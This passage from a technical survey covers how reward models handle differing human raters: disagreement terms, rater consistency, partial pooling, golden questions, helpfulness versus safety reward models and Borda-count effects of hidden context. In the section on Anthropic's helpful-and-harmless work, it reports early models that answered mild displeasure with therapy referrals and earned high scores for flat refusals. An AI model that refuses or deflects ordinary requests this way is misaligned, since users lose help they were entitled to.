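Yu and colleagues tried the procedure on simulated datasets of 3,000 comparisons, with 50 runs for each type of data. When the judges differed only in sensitivity, the procedure left out the disagreement term in all 50 runs, based on held-out labels. It also left the term out in 48 runs when they randomly reversed 10% of the labels, and in 48 when the disagreement was very small. When the disagreement was substantial, it included the term every time. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some disagreement may still exist when the data don't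 support including the term, as in the 48 runs with very small disagreement.

In another simulation, apparent disagreement came entirely from differences in expertise. Six judges were reliable on mathematics and nearly random on coding, while three were reliable on coding and nearly random on mathematics. The models had no information about which subject each comparison belonged to. The model with a disagreement term recovered the correct ranking in 48 of 50 runs, the model with only separate sensitivities did so in 35, and the ordinary pooled model did so in none. Within each subject, these judges differed only in how reliably they followed a common ranking. Combining the subjects can make such differences look like differences in preference, so it is worth repeating a failed Swait–Louviere test within each subject.

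### Results with real judges

Yu and colleagues then compared the three models on four datasets. They measured how often each model correctly predicted held-out labels.

| Dataset | One scale for all | Scale for each judge | Scales and disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 58% | 58% | 65% |
| MT-Bench | 70% | 70% | 76% |
| UltraFeedback | 61% | 62% | 70% |
| Dataset by Xu and colleagues | 61% | 61% | 62% |

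Separate scales made almost no difference to accuracy, as expected, because accuracy ignores confidence. The disagreement term improved accuracy by 6 to 8 percentage points in the three public datasets, which is good evidence that those judges differ in more than scale. This improvement doesn't show that the consensus ranking is more accurate, because the model can predict different choices for different judges.

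The disagreement term also helped identify judges with an unusual influence on the result. On Chatbot Arena, GLM-4.5-Air had very high sensitivity to the consensus but also unusually large disagreement with it. A model with only one number per judge could make GLM-4.5-Air look especially good. Yu and colleagues recommend examining such judges and refitting the model without them.

They also added noisy judges to the data and measured how stable the original ranking remained. At the highest level of noise on Chatbot Arena, the new model had a stability score of 0.82, compared with 0.46 for separate scales and 0.21 for a single scale. On the dataset by Xu and colleagues, however, the new model scored slightly lower than separate scales, at 0.33 against 0.36. On MT-Bench, the new model scored 1.00, and separate scales were less stable than a single scale, at 0.67 against 0.85.

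A biased source did much more damage than noise. Yu and colleagues added one that consistently favoured a fixed set of candidates and supplied about as many comparisons as all the original judges together. They then calculated the rank correlation between each model's rankings before and after the addition. For the model with a disagreement term, it was 0.17 on Chatbot Arena, 0.23 on MT-Bench and 0.62 on UltraFeedback, where the results varied widely between runs. These correlations were higher than those of the other two models, but little of the original ranking survived on Chatbot Arena or MT-Bench. On the dataset by Xu and colleagues, the correlation was about −0.33 for all three models.

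## Estimating the consistency of individual raters

A group's scale doesn't show differences between its members. Raters with the same instructions may still differ in how carefully they read, how much they know and how soon they tire. One could estimate a separate scale for each rater, but raters can be unreliable in ways other than having a low scale, and most supply too few labels for a precise estimate.

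### Poor judgement or random answers

Besides having a low scale, a rater may be unreliable by flipping labels at random, which causes mistakes on easy comparisons as well as close ones. In this model, the rater judges with a scale of 1 but records the opposite choice with a fixed probability f:

P(A over B) = (1 − f)σ(Δ) + f(1 − σ(Δ)).

A flip rate of 25% is equivalent to tossing a coin for half the questions, because half of the tosses match the choice the rater would have made anyway. Coin tossing can't produce a flip rate above 50%, so a higher rate means the rater mostly records the opposite of what a careful rater would choose.

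Crowd-BT, a crowdsourcing method from Chen and colleagues (2013), adds this kind of unreliability to the Bradley–Terry model. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes it as treating each rater as a mixture of a skilled rater and a random one. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) presents both models and gives each rater a commitment level between 0 and 1. This level is the probability of answering seriously in one model and the scale in the other.

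The table compares a rater who has a scale of 0.25 with one who flips 25% of their labels.

| Reward gap | Scale of 0.25: better response chosen | Flip rate of 25%: better response chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 62% |
| 4 | 73% | 74% |
| 8 | 88% | 75% |
| 12 | 95% | 75% |

One rater would have to supply nearly 8,000 labels at a gap of 4 before the difference exceeded two standard errors, but 20 labels are often enough at a gap of 12. If we classify anyone who makes three or more mistakes as a flipper, we misclassify about 7% of the low-scale raters and 9% of the flippers. We therefore need some very easy comparisons in a dataset to tell which model fits.

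The choice of model also affects the estimated rewards. Suppose a rater picks the worse of two responses whose rewards differ by 12. With a scale of 0.25, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the gap is 0.24 in magnitude, so the label pulls the two rewards noticeably closer together. With a flip rate of 25%, the derivative is about 0.00001, because carelessness explains the label almost completely. The flipping model therefore keeps blunders from distorting the rewards, but the label would also have almost no effect if the rater had a serious objection to the response that others preferred.

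### Consistency of model judges

Qian and colleagues compared both approaches using eight language models as judges. Their method, BT-σ, gives each judge its own scale, like the judge-aware ranking model of Xu and colleagues, but it uses the probability that a judge assigns to each response instead of only its final choice. The σ is the noise spread, 1/λ. The judges compared summaries of news articles (SummEval) and replies in conversations (Topical-Chat) on four quality criteria per dataset. The next table gives the average rank correlation with human scores, multiplied by 100.

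| Method | Labels used | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scale for all judges | choices | 47.34 | 57.26 |
| Scale for each judge | choices | 48.31 | 60.15 |
| Crowd-BT | choices | 48.35 | not tested |
| One scale for all judges | probabilities | 49.40 | 58.50 |
| Scale for each judge | probabilities | 50.50 | 59.84 |

Qian and colleagues conclude that BT-σ outperforms Crowd-BT, but they gave BT-σ the judges' probabilities and Crowd-BT only their choices. When both methods used choices, the results were practically identical. Human raters usually record only a choice, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer a scale to a flip rate for them. It does suggest that either way of allowing for unreliable judges is better than ignoring the problem, although the gains are modest and results on some individual criteria got slightly worse.

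The researchers also tried adjusting each judge's probabilities to match the same human scores they used for testing. BT-σ didn't use those scores, but it still did slightly better on SummEval and clearly better on Topical-Chat.

To check what the estimated scales measure, Qian and colleagues counted loops, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Judges with higher scales produced fewer loops, with a correlation of about 0.9 on both datasets. Their rankings also agreed better with human scores, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.67. These figures come from only eight judges. The loop counts probably also include some position bias. For one Topical-Chat criterion, the average share of loops was 0.44, but it can't exceed 0.40 with six replies and one winner per pair, so the judges must sometimes have changed their verdict when the replies swapped places.

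The paper is only partly right that BT-σ rewards internal consistency instead of agreement with the majority, and so can give a consistent minority more influence. A decisive judge can outweigh several hesitant ones, but if the majority is equally decisive, a judge with consistent but unusual standards still gets a low scale, as in the model of Xu and colleagues.

### Why raters with few labels need partial pooling

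Each model judge compared every pair of responses, which provides thousands of labels, but a human rater may supply only ten. Suppose 1,000 equally consistent raters each label ten comparisons and have the average rater's 73% chance of choosing the better response in each. About 44 would appear infallible because they get all ten right, in which case the likelihood keeps rising as the scale grows and the estimate is infinite. About 100 would appear useless because they get five or fewer right, which leads to an estimate of zero or below.

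Partial pooling reduces this problem by pulling each rater's estimate towards the average. Let α̂_j be the estimated log-scale of rater j, V_j its sampling variance, ᾱ the average log-scale and τ² the true variance of log-scales between raters. The new estimate is

α_j = ω_j α̂_j + (1 − ω_j)ᾱ, where ω_j = τ²/(τ² + V_j).

The weight ω_j is close to 1 if the rater's own labels determine the scale precisely and close to 0 if they provide little information about it. A small τ² also lowers the weight, because an extreme estimate is more likely to be due to chance if raters are similar. One can estimate τ² by subtracting the average sampling variance from the variance of the raters' estimates. Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes, because it uses the data to estimate both the average towards which the raters' estimates move and the spread around it.

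The table assumes a τ² of 0.25, which means a typical rater's scale differs from the average by a factor of about 1.6. Each rater labels comparisons like those above, and the scale estimated from their own labels is three times the average.

| Labels from the rater | Weight on the rater's own estimate | Scale after partial pooling, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 2.2 |
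| 500 | 0.96 | 2.9 |

### Partial pooling of 1,394 PRISM raters

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied partial pooling to the 0–100 ratings of 1,394 people in PRISM. This is a single-author workshop paper, and its method calibrates ratings, not pairwise choices. Raj first trained one reward model on preference labels from PRISM. For each rater, he then fitted a straight line that converts the model's reward into that rater's score:

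score = a_j · reward + b_j + error.

The slope a_j is the number of points the rater adds for each unit of reward, and the offset b_j is the score they give a response with a reward of zero. PEBS pulls each rater's slope and offset towards the average, using the weight given above. It does not change the reward model.

| Method | Typical error in predicted ratings (points) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
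| One line for everyone | 25.52 | none (baseline) |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 | 7.02% |
| Partial pooling | 23.33 | 8.58% |

Most of the improvement comes from letting the raters differ. Partial pooling mainly reduces the data needed to do this. It beat the common line once a rater had given five ratings, while separate lines needed about 20 just to match it. At around three ratings, though, partial pooling was worse than the common line. The overall reduction fell to 5.88% when Raj predicted ratings from conversations he had left out of the calibration.

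Partial pooling made predictions worse for 28% of raters. Estimates for raters with few ratings move furthest towards the average, and Raj warns that these raters may come disproportionately from underrepresented groups. He recommends checking the effect on minority raters when unusual views matter to a decision.

Only a small part of the gain is relevant to preference labels. Adjusting the offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, and adjusting the slopes alone reduced it by 0.74%. An offset describes how generous a rater is, so it cancels when the same rater compares two responses. The counterpart of λ is the slope divided by the spread of the rater's errors, because someone who uses the whole range from 0 to 100 can have a steep slope and still rate erratically. PEBS, however, assumes the same spread for all raters.

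PEBS did not change how often the predictions ranked a pair correctly, which was 68.34% with and without partial pooling. This is because a line with a positive slope keeps the rewards in the same order. If two responses have rewards of 1 and 2, a line with slope 10 and offset 50 gives scores of 60 and 70, and one with slope 20 and offset 30 gives 50 and 70, so the second response scores higher in both cases. One of the 1,394 raters had a slightly negative slope, but this didn't affect the measured accuracy. The argument applies only if the reward model is left unchanged. If the raters' scales enter the joint likelihood, the rewards change and so can their order.

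A correction that leaves the order unchanged can still make predicted probabilities more accurate. Raj reports that the average log-likelihood loss on pairs fell by 5.7%, but the median change was close to zero. He attributes the improvement to a minority of raters with unusual offsets, which is puzzling because offsets should cancel within a pair.

He also ran a small training experiment. A language model trained on the uncorrected reward got worse once it had moved a certain distance from its starting point, while a model trained on the corrected reward did not. This difference may be due to a change in the reward's scale, because multiplying a reward by a constant has the same effect on the training objective as dividing the KL coefficient by that constant. One would have to rule out this simpler explanation before attributing the difference to partial pooling.

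### Where PEBS failed to transfer

The method reduced the error on PluriHarms by 9.66%, and it worked on both PRISM and PluriHarms with each of three reward models. On MultiPref, whose raters compare responses on a five-point scale, it reduced the error by only 0.5%, although Raj's formula for forecasting the gain had predicted 18%. He attributes the gap to the formula's assumption that ratings are normally distributed. MultiPref is the dataset most similar to ordinary preference labels, so this result matters more for pairwise pooling than the successes on 0–100 ratings.

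HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so in another set of experiments Raj treated its five quality attributes, such as coherence and verbosity, as five raters. With a reward model trained to predict coherence, the correction reduced the error on coherence by 42% for Phi-3-medium but increased it by 171% for Llama-3-8B and by 110% for Yi-1.5-34B. The Llama and Yi models predicted nearly the same coherence for every response. This may explain why their errors increased, since a slope is very uncertain when the predictor hardly varies, but Raj doesn't claim to have established the cause. Because attributes aren't people, these experiments reveal more about the reward models than about differences between raters.

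### Slopes and offsets of eight clinicians

Partial pooling with the formula above requires a finite estimate for each rater, which pairwise labels don't always provide. An alternative is to fit all the raters together and subtract from the log-likelihood a penalty that grows as a rater's scale moves away from the average. Even a rater who makes no mistakes then gets a finite scale.

Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, used this method for MENTAT, a dataset of questions about psychiatric practice. Fifty-seven questions, on triage and documentation, have several defensible answers, such as whether to admit a patient involuntarily. Eight clinicians rated the five answers to each question from 0 to 100, producing 657 sets of ratings. The researchers turned these into pairwise choices, leaving out ties, and fitted

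P_a(i over j) = σ(γ_a + α_a(β_i − β_j)).

Here β is the reward of an answer, α_a is the scale of clinician a and γ_a is an offset. The penalties pull every α_a towards 1 and every γ_a towards 0. Lamparth and colleagues also limited the scales to between 0.5 and 2. They believed that most disagreement between clinicians was legitimate and wanted to remove only a little noise. They report that the results do not change significantly without the limits.

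The scale has its usual meaning, but the offset is harder to interpret. With an offset of 1, the model gives answer i a 73% chance of beating an equally good answer j. If j is listed first instead, j gets the 73% chance. The offset therefore measures a preference for whichever answer comes first in the pair. Lamparth and colleagues want it to represent habits such as favouring few answers overall, but a clinician's general strictness cancels out in pairwise choices.

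As a check, the researchers looked at where the model ranked the answer the question's author considered best. The model with individual slopes and offsets always placed it among the top three of the five answers, while the ordinary Bradley–Terry model sometimes placed it fourth or fifth. They acknowledge that this measure isn't ideal. The questions are meant to be ambiguous, so the author's choice may not be the one most clinicians would prefer.

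### Repeated questions and questions with known answers

The methods so far estimate a rater's consistency from how well their labels fit a reward, which is itself estimated from their own and other people's labels. A rater with unusual values can therefore look careless. Asking raters additional questions can measure consistency more directly.

The simplest check is to ask the same question twice. If a rater chooses the better response with probability p each time, independently, their two answers agree with probability

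a = p² + (1 − p)².

Solving for p gives p = (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. A rater who agrees with themselves 79% of the time has a p of 88%, so their scale times the reward gap is 2. For a rater who agrees with themselves 53% of the time, the product is 0.5. If both answered the same questions, with similar reward gaps, the first rater's scale is four times the second's.

With 100 repeated questions, the range within one standard error of the estimated product is 1.8 to 2.3 for the first rater, but 0 to 0.85 for the second. Repeating questions is therefore better for confirming that a rater is consistent than for measuring how inconsistent they are. Raters may also remember their first answers, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

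Repeated questions can distinguish a careless rater from one with different values. A rater who always chooses the shorter response will agree with themselves every time, but their fitted scale will be near zero if the common reward is unrelated to length. A low fitted scale with high agreement on repeats therefore suggests that the rater has different preferences or a bias.

A second option is to include questions with known answers, often called golden questions. Liu and colleagues argue that these should have a clear answer and look like the other questions. A rater who recognises the test questions may concentrate only on those. They chose pairs for which a reward model's predicted probability was furthest from 50%. On most of the six datasets, the model's preference matched the human label for more than 90% of the tenth of pairs with the most certain predictions.

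They then tested the questions with 90 people on the research platform Prolific. Some of the golden questions were ordinary comparisons chosen in this way, and others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". People who answered every golden question correctly were more accurate on the remaining comparisons than people who missed at least one. The difference was larger when the golden questions were ordinary comparisons, so these identified good raters better than explicit instructions did.

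Very easy questions mainly detect carelessness, because raters with scales of 1 and 2 both answer them correctly almost every time. Choosing questions with a reward model is also risky, because if the model learned a bias that most raters share, raters without it will fail the test. Liu and colleagues suggest that experts review the selected questions.

Paying a bonus for good performance makes consistency harder to measure because raters can adjust their effort to the test. If effort were fixed and above the required level, the uncertainty about who passes would shrink exponentially with the number of golden questions. Liu and colleagues prove that with strategic raters, the variance of the outcome shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions. A more precise test lets raters save effort by staying just above the pass mark, where the result remains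 uncertain. Going from 25 questions to 100 reduces the variance by a factor of about 2.4. Liu and colleagues recommend a few dozen questions, or up to a hundred.

### Calibration with a known reward

If the reward gap of every comparison is known, one can estimate a rater's scale without estimating any rewards. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied this approach with navigation tasks on a grid. They assigned points to the colours of the squares, told people to act as if those points were their goal, and chose the scale that made their answers most probable. For comparisons, this means maximising

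Σᵢ log σ(λΔᵢ),

where Δᵢ is the known reward of the chosen route minus that of the rejected one. If someone answers 20 comparisons with a gap of 1 and gets 15 right, the estimate is log(15/5) = 1.1. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 2.1, so a calibration of this length gives only a rough idea of the scale.

In simulations, Ghosal and colleagues estimated the scale from answers to five questions for each of four known rewards. They then used it to infer an unknown reward from five more answers. When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted scale led to much better decisions than the default value of 1, and to almost the same decisions as the true scale. It also helped when people made systematic errors, such as focusing too much on immediate rewards, but not when they were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. For those optimistic or pessimistic people,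 the best-fitting scale varied more from one reward to another, so a scale fitted on one task was less useful for the next.

The researchers also tested the method on seven people, who compared routes and also demonstrated routes using controls that made the vehicle slip. Fitting the scale improved the rewards learned from the demonstrations, but made little difference for the comparisons because people answered those almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the system could choose which kind of question to ask, because with the default scale it overestimated how informative the clumsy demonstrations would be.

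### Too high or too low

In the simulations, overestimating the scale did more damage than underestimating it, and Ghosal and colleagues support this with three propositions. One of them is that if a person chooses an option worse than the best one by d, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most e^(−λd), where λ is the assumed scale. A high assumed scale therefore makes the true reward look very improbable after a single mistake. When two options differ in reward by 2, the probability of the wrong choice is 27% at a scale of 0.5, 12% at a scale of 1, and 0.005% at a scale of 5.

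According to another proposition, assuming a higher scale makes the estimate more confident. At a scale of zero, answers don't change beliefs about the reward. At an infinite scale, each answer rules out every reward under which another option would have been better. The proof covers these two extremes but not every scale between them.

The third result is meant to show that underestimating the scale is safe. It states that if a person never makes mistakes, the true reward is among the most probable ones at any assumed scale. The proof omits the denominator of the choice probability, and the result is not generally true. At a scale of 1, the probability of choosing A over B is 73% if the reward gap is 1 and 99% if it is 5. A gap of 5 therefore fits the choice better, even if the true gap is 1. A ranks first with either gap, so the error affects the size of the reward more than the order.

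Ghosal and colleagues advise choosing a low value when the scale is uncertain. This makes sense for their experiments, where the candidate rewards had fixed sizes. But a reward model's unit is arbitrary, so only the raters' relative scales matter, and underestimating one rater's scale can also produce a wrong ranking.

Suppose careful raters have a scale of 1, and their labels put B 4 units above A. Hasty raters have a scale of 0.25 and prefer C to A with log-odds of 0.5, which puts C 2 units above A. If we underestimate the hasty raters' scale as 0.1, we put C 5 units above A and wrongly rank it above B.

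Calibration also requires people to adopt someone else's goal, which Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult outside simple tasks. For language models, one could insert different numbers of factual errors into copies of an accurate response. This would measure how reliably raters notice errors, but not how consistently they judge tone or usefulness.

### Scales that vary by subject

A rater may be consistent on one subject and nearly random on another. Suppose a doctor has a scale of 2 on medical questions and 0.2 on programming questions, and a programmer has the reverse. With a reward gap of 1 and an equal mix of subjects, each chooses the better response about 72% of the time, which corresponds to a single scale of about 0.9. A model with one scale per rater would therefore weight their labels equally on both subjects, even though the doctor's labels on medical questions contain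 about 42 times as much information about the reward gap as the programmer's.

The statistical survey of RLHF by Liu and colleagues describes two ways to relax the assumption of one fixed scale. The first is to estimate a separate scale for each rater and type of prompt. These estimates can also be used to choose the rater and the comparison together, for example by sending medical questions to raters who have been consistent on them. But this approach spreads each rater's labels over several estimates. If 500 raters each label four types of prompt, there are 2,000 scales to estimate. Partial pooling can help here too, by pulling a rater's scale for each type of prompt towards that rater's average.

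The second way is to predict the scale from information about the rater or the prompt. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, alternate between improving the reward with the scales fixed and improving the formula for the scales with the reward fixed. They also derive confidence bounds for the rewards, and choose among several responses by picking the one with the highest lower bound rather than the highest estimated reward. A response with an estimated reward of 1.6 ± 0.4 would then beat one with 2.0 ± 1.5, because its lower bound is 1.2 and the other's is 0.5.

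This approach needs information that predicts consistency, and demographic data may not be enough. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, politics or fluency in English predicted the PRISM raters' slopes and offsets. Only the link between gender and the offset remained significant after he corrected for the number of tests, and it explained less than 2% of the variation. A formula based on weak predictors would give a careful person a low scale because of their group. Relevant qualifications or results on golden questions from the same subject are more plausible predictors.

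More detailed scales don't always improve the result much. Qian and colleagues also estimated a separate scale for each judge and criterion, and the average correlation rose by only 0.1 to 0.2 points on the 100-point scale used above. But their criteria all concerned the same summaries or conversations, so the judges' knowledge of the subject hardly varied between criteria. The case for separate scales is stronger when a dataset mixes medicine, code and casual conversation, as in the simulation by Yu and colleagues, where differences in expertise looked like differences in preference.

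## When the instructions ask for different things

Suppose one group of raters is told to choose the more helpful response and another the more cautious one. When a user asks about combining two medicines, the first group may favour a full answer and the second a referral to a pharmacist. A relative scale can make either group's choices noisier, but it can't change which response that group prefers. If the test for proportional weights fails for this reason, a developer can still use all the labels, but must decide how much weight to give the helpfulness labels and the caution labels.

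### One reward model for two opposing tasks

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early case at the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers talked to a language model and chose between two responses at each turn. For the helpfulness dataset, they asked for help with a task and picked the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness dataset, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, which counted as the worse one in training. The researchers largely let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The datasets contained about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.

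A reward model trained on only one of these datasets did far worse than chance on the other. This makes sense because the more helpful answer to someone planning a robbery is usually the more harmful one. The scale needed to predict the harmlessness labels from the helpfulness reward would probably be negative.

Bai and colleagues nevertheless trained one reward model on both datasets, and it learned both tasks. They suggest that the model may first identify the kind of conversation and then score the response accordingly. It can do this because each instruction was used with a different kind of prompt. If both groups had labelled the same prompts, the pooled data would have contained contradictory labels, with nothing in the text to indicate which instruction the rater had been given.

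Mixing the labels hurt larger networks less. Giving the harmlessness labels ten times the weight reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for a network with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. Adding labels for the quality of summaries did not hurt large networks, so the difficulty came from the content of the two instructions rather than from mixing datasets.

Early language models trained on this reward recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. Because the raters picked the worse response at every turn, their conversations rarely contained a thoughtful reply to a harmful request, and a flat refusal was enough for a very high score. Using more helpfulness prompts in training partly solved this. The researchers recommend asking raters to choose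 the better response instead, although some crowdworkers in early trials found it confusing to provoke harm while choosing the least harmful reply.

Keeping the two datasets separate also let Anthropic later train a purely helpful model on the helpfulness labels alone. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), its researchers used this model as the starting point for a new way of teaching harmlessness. They could not have done this if the labels had been pooled without recording which instruction each rater was given.

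### Separate reward models

Meta trained two reward models for its chatbot, one for helpfulness and one for safety (*Llama 2*, 2023). Its researchers argue that two models have an easier task because a single model would also have to learn to tell adversarial prompts from innocent ones. The following table shows how often each model predicted the raters' choices.

| Test labels | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
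|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, all comparisons | 63.2% | 56.2% |
| Helpfulness, one response "significantly better" | 80.7% | 64.6% |
| Safety, all comparisons | 62.8% | 64.5% |
| Safety, one response "significantly better" | 89.9% | 94.3% |

Meta's helpfulness and safety models were each the best at their own task. Neither fell below chance on the other task, whereas Anthropic's single-task models did. This difference doesn't show that Meta's instructions conflicted less, because the helpfulness model's training data included safety labels and about a tenth of the safety model's data concerned helpfulness.

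Training the chatbot required a single reward. Meta used the safety score if its researchers had tagged the prompt as likely to elicit an unsafe response, or if that score was below 0.15. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score. On the safety test set, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe responses fell below it. Under this rule, the other 45% would get the safety score only if their prompts had been tagged.

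This rule is meant to make safety a constraint that no amount of helpfulness can outweigh, but it compares scores from two networks that have no common unit. Suppose that, for an untagged prompt, one response has a safety score of 0.14, while another is perfectly safe but has a helpfulness score of 0.05. The rule uses these scores as the rewards, so the unsafe response gets the higher reward. Meta later converted the combined scores to log-odds and standardised them, but neither step changes the order of the scores.

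A weighted sum of the two rewards has a similar problem, because each reward is measured in units of its own group's noise. Suppose response A beats B by 2 units on helpfulness and loses to it by 1.5 on safety. With equal weights, A wins. If the safety raters had been twice as consistent, the same underlying preferences would have produced a safety gap of 3, and B would have won. It is safer to give both rewards the same spread on a common set of responses, then choose the weights by looking at the decisions they lead to. Separate models also can't learn from each other's labels, which wastes useful data when one group is small and both groups agree about most things.

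### A shared reward with corrections

To use that agreement, one can give each group g a reward made up of a shared part and a correction:

r_g(x, y) = r₀(x, y) + d_g(x, y).

The model can use all raters' labels to learn the shared reward r₀, such as that an incoherent answer is bad, while the corrections d_g capture differences between the groups' instructions. A penalty on large corrections partially pools the groups, so the reward for a group with few labels stays close to r₀.

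The labels alone don't determine this split, because adding any function to r₀ and subtracting it from every correction leaves the predictions unchanged. Requiring the corrections to average zero across the groups makes r₀ the average of the groups' rewards, as in the consensus model of Yu and colleagues. As with group scales, the groups also need to label some of the same prompts. The penalty can hide a small group's serious but rare objection by keeping that group's correction near zero.

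One can choose a reference group and set its correction to zero instead of averaging the groups. The shared reward is then the reference group's reward, and the other groups' labels only help to estimate it. Morikawa and colleagues did something similar when they estimated the general appeal of each mode of transport from real choices alone.

Suppose experts' labels put A ahead of B by 0.5, with a standard error of 0.4. After adjustment for scale, a much larger set of crowd labels puts A ahead by 1.5, with a standard error of 0.05. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance gives 1.48, which is almost the same as the crowd's estimate alone. Now suppose that comparisons labelled by both groups show that the true gap between two items typically differs by 0.5 from one group to the other. As an estimate of the experts' view, the crowd's figure then has a variance of 0.05² + 0.5²,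 or about 0.25, and the combined estimate is 0.89. The crowd's weight can't rise above 39%, however many labels it adds.

This protection relies on the typical difference between the groups. If the crowd shares a misconception, its error on the comparisons it affects may be much larger than 0.5, and the combined estimate will still lean too far towards the misconception.

### Giving the reward model the instruction

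A reward model can also take the instruction as input, along with the prompt and response. It can then learn that "choose the safer answer" and "avoid risky advice" mean nearly the same thing, and may generalise to an instruction that no rater received.

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) studied this approach in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. One of their examples is the question of why the sky is blue, where the better answer depends on whether the user wants a scientific explanation or one for a five-year-old. They used GPT-4 Turbo to create more than 20,000 examples in matched pairs. Each pair has the same two responses in two different contexts, and the preference reverses between them, so a model that ignores the context can't do better than chance.

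The next table shows how often models based on Mistral-7B agreed with the reference labels. The last column is for a model the researchers trained to use context.

| Dataset | No context | Context added | Context added, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched reversals | 51.0% | 86.7% | 98.5% |
| Multifaceted Bench | 51.6% | 67.9% | 78.7% |
| HHH | 89.1% | 90.5% | 91.9% |
| Reward Bench | 81.8% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
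| Chatbot Arena | 77.6% | 85.9% | 90.9% |

An ordinary reward model therefore uses an instruction to some extent, but often not enough. The near-perfect score on the reversals is less impressive than it looks, because Pitis and colleagues trained the model on the same kind of data and designed the examples to be easy once the context is known. Multifaceted Bench, which other researchers created, is a better test of whether the skill carries over to other data.

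Pitis and colleagues also derive a bound on the error. Let Δ_c be the true reward gap under the correct context c, let Δ̂_c be the model's estimate of it, and let ĉ be the context that the model assumes. Then

|Δ_c − Δ̂_ĉ| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|.

The first term is the error the model would make with the correct context, and the second is the error added by assuming the wrong one. Recording each group's instruction removes the second term for the training labels. But someone has to decide which instruction to give the reward model when it is used to train a chatbot. An instruction to reward both helpfulness and caution doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other.

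*PIRA* (Xue, 2025) averages the rewards that a model gives under several instructions instead of choosing one instruction. A language model wrote the instructions and people revised them. Each is a complete guide to judging a response, with its own wording and emphasis. During training, Xue attached a randomly chosen instruction to each existing preference label. With a Llama 3 model, using an instruction raised accuracy on a cleaned version of Anthropic's labels from 64.3% to 73.0%, and averaging over four raised it to 73.9%. In another test, using six instructions instead of one raised accuracy from 73.2% to 74.4% but took six times as much computation.

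These results concern different wordings of roughly the same question. The human labels were the same whichever instruction the model was given, so they gave no training signal that instructions can conflict. Averaging can remove the quirks of a particular wording, but averaging over "be helpful" and "be cautious" produces a compromise that weights the two equally, whether or not anyone intended that.

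### Leaving the instruction out

If the model doesn't see the instruction, the instruction is hidden context, which *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines as something that affects the labels but is missing from the data. The paper shows that with hidden context, ordinary reward modelling ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the probability that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative.

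Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof for the case of unlimited labels and a separate reward for each response. Let P_ij be the share of all raters who choose i over j, and suppose every pair is equally common. At the maximum of the pooled likelihood, the derivative with respect to each reward is zero, which means that

Σ_j σ(r_i − r_j) = Σ_j P_ij.

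The right side is the Borda score multiplied by the number of alternatives. If we add ½ to both sides for a comparison of i with itself, the left side becomes the same increasing function of r_i for every response. A response with a higher Borda score therefore has a higher reward.

This ranking can differ from the ranking by average reward. Suppose 70% of the labels for every pair come from raters told to reward helpfulness and 30% from raters told to reward caution. Both groups have a scale of 1, and we assume for now that a unit of reward means the same in both groups.

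| | Full answer | Answer with a warning | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the helpfulness group | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for the caution group | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Average reward | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Borda score | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Reward fitted to the pooled labels | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0 |

The full answer ranks first in the pooled labels, although it has the lowest average reward. The caution group strongly objects to it, but their probability of choosing it can't fall below zero. Raters choose the full answer over the refusal 61.9% of the time. If the caution group thought the full answer was 50 units worse than the refusal instead of 5, this share would fall only to 61.7%.

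In Siththaranjan and colleagues' general account, both rankings average a function of the reward over the hidden contexts. Average reward uses the reward itself, while Borda count uses the share of alternatives with a lower reward. That share typically follows an S-shaped curve that flattens out at both ends, so extreme rewards count for less. In their example, preference learning gives too little weight to a minority of low-income students who care a great deal about receiving information on Pell Grants, a form of US financial aid.

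Some people defend Borda count because it often favours a response that most people find acceptable over one that divides them. Critics reply that this favours bland responses. Borda count also doesn't always rank the compromise first. In the example, it ranks the answer with a warning second.

A Borda score also depends on which alternatives the raters saw. The full answer beats the refusal more often than the answer with a warning does, so adding ten paraphrases of the refusal would widen the full answer's lead. The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, but someone must decide how to measure similarity.

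Real reward models don't have a free parameter for each response, which can cause worse errors. According to the same survey, a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank two responses in the opposite order to the one every rater prefers, because the weights that best fit the other comparisons may get this pair wrong.

### Why unrecorded groups stay hidden

Pairwise labels from anonymous raters can't be used to recover the groups afterwards, however many labels there are. In the example, 61.9% of raters choose the full answer over the refusal. The same share would result if every rater preferred the full answer by 0.48 units. The average reward would then be higher for the full answer, whereas in the example it is 0.1 units higher for the refusal.

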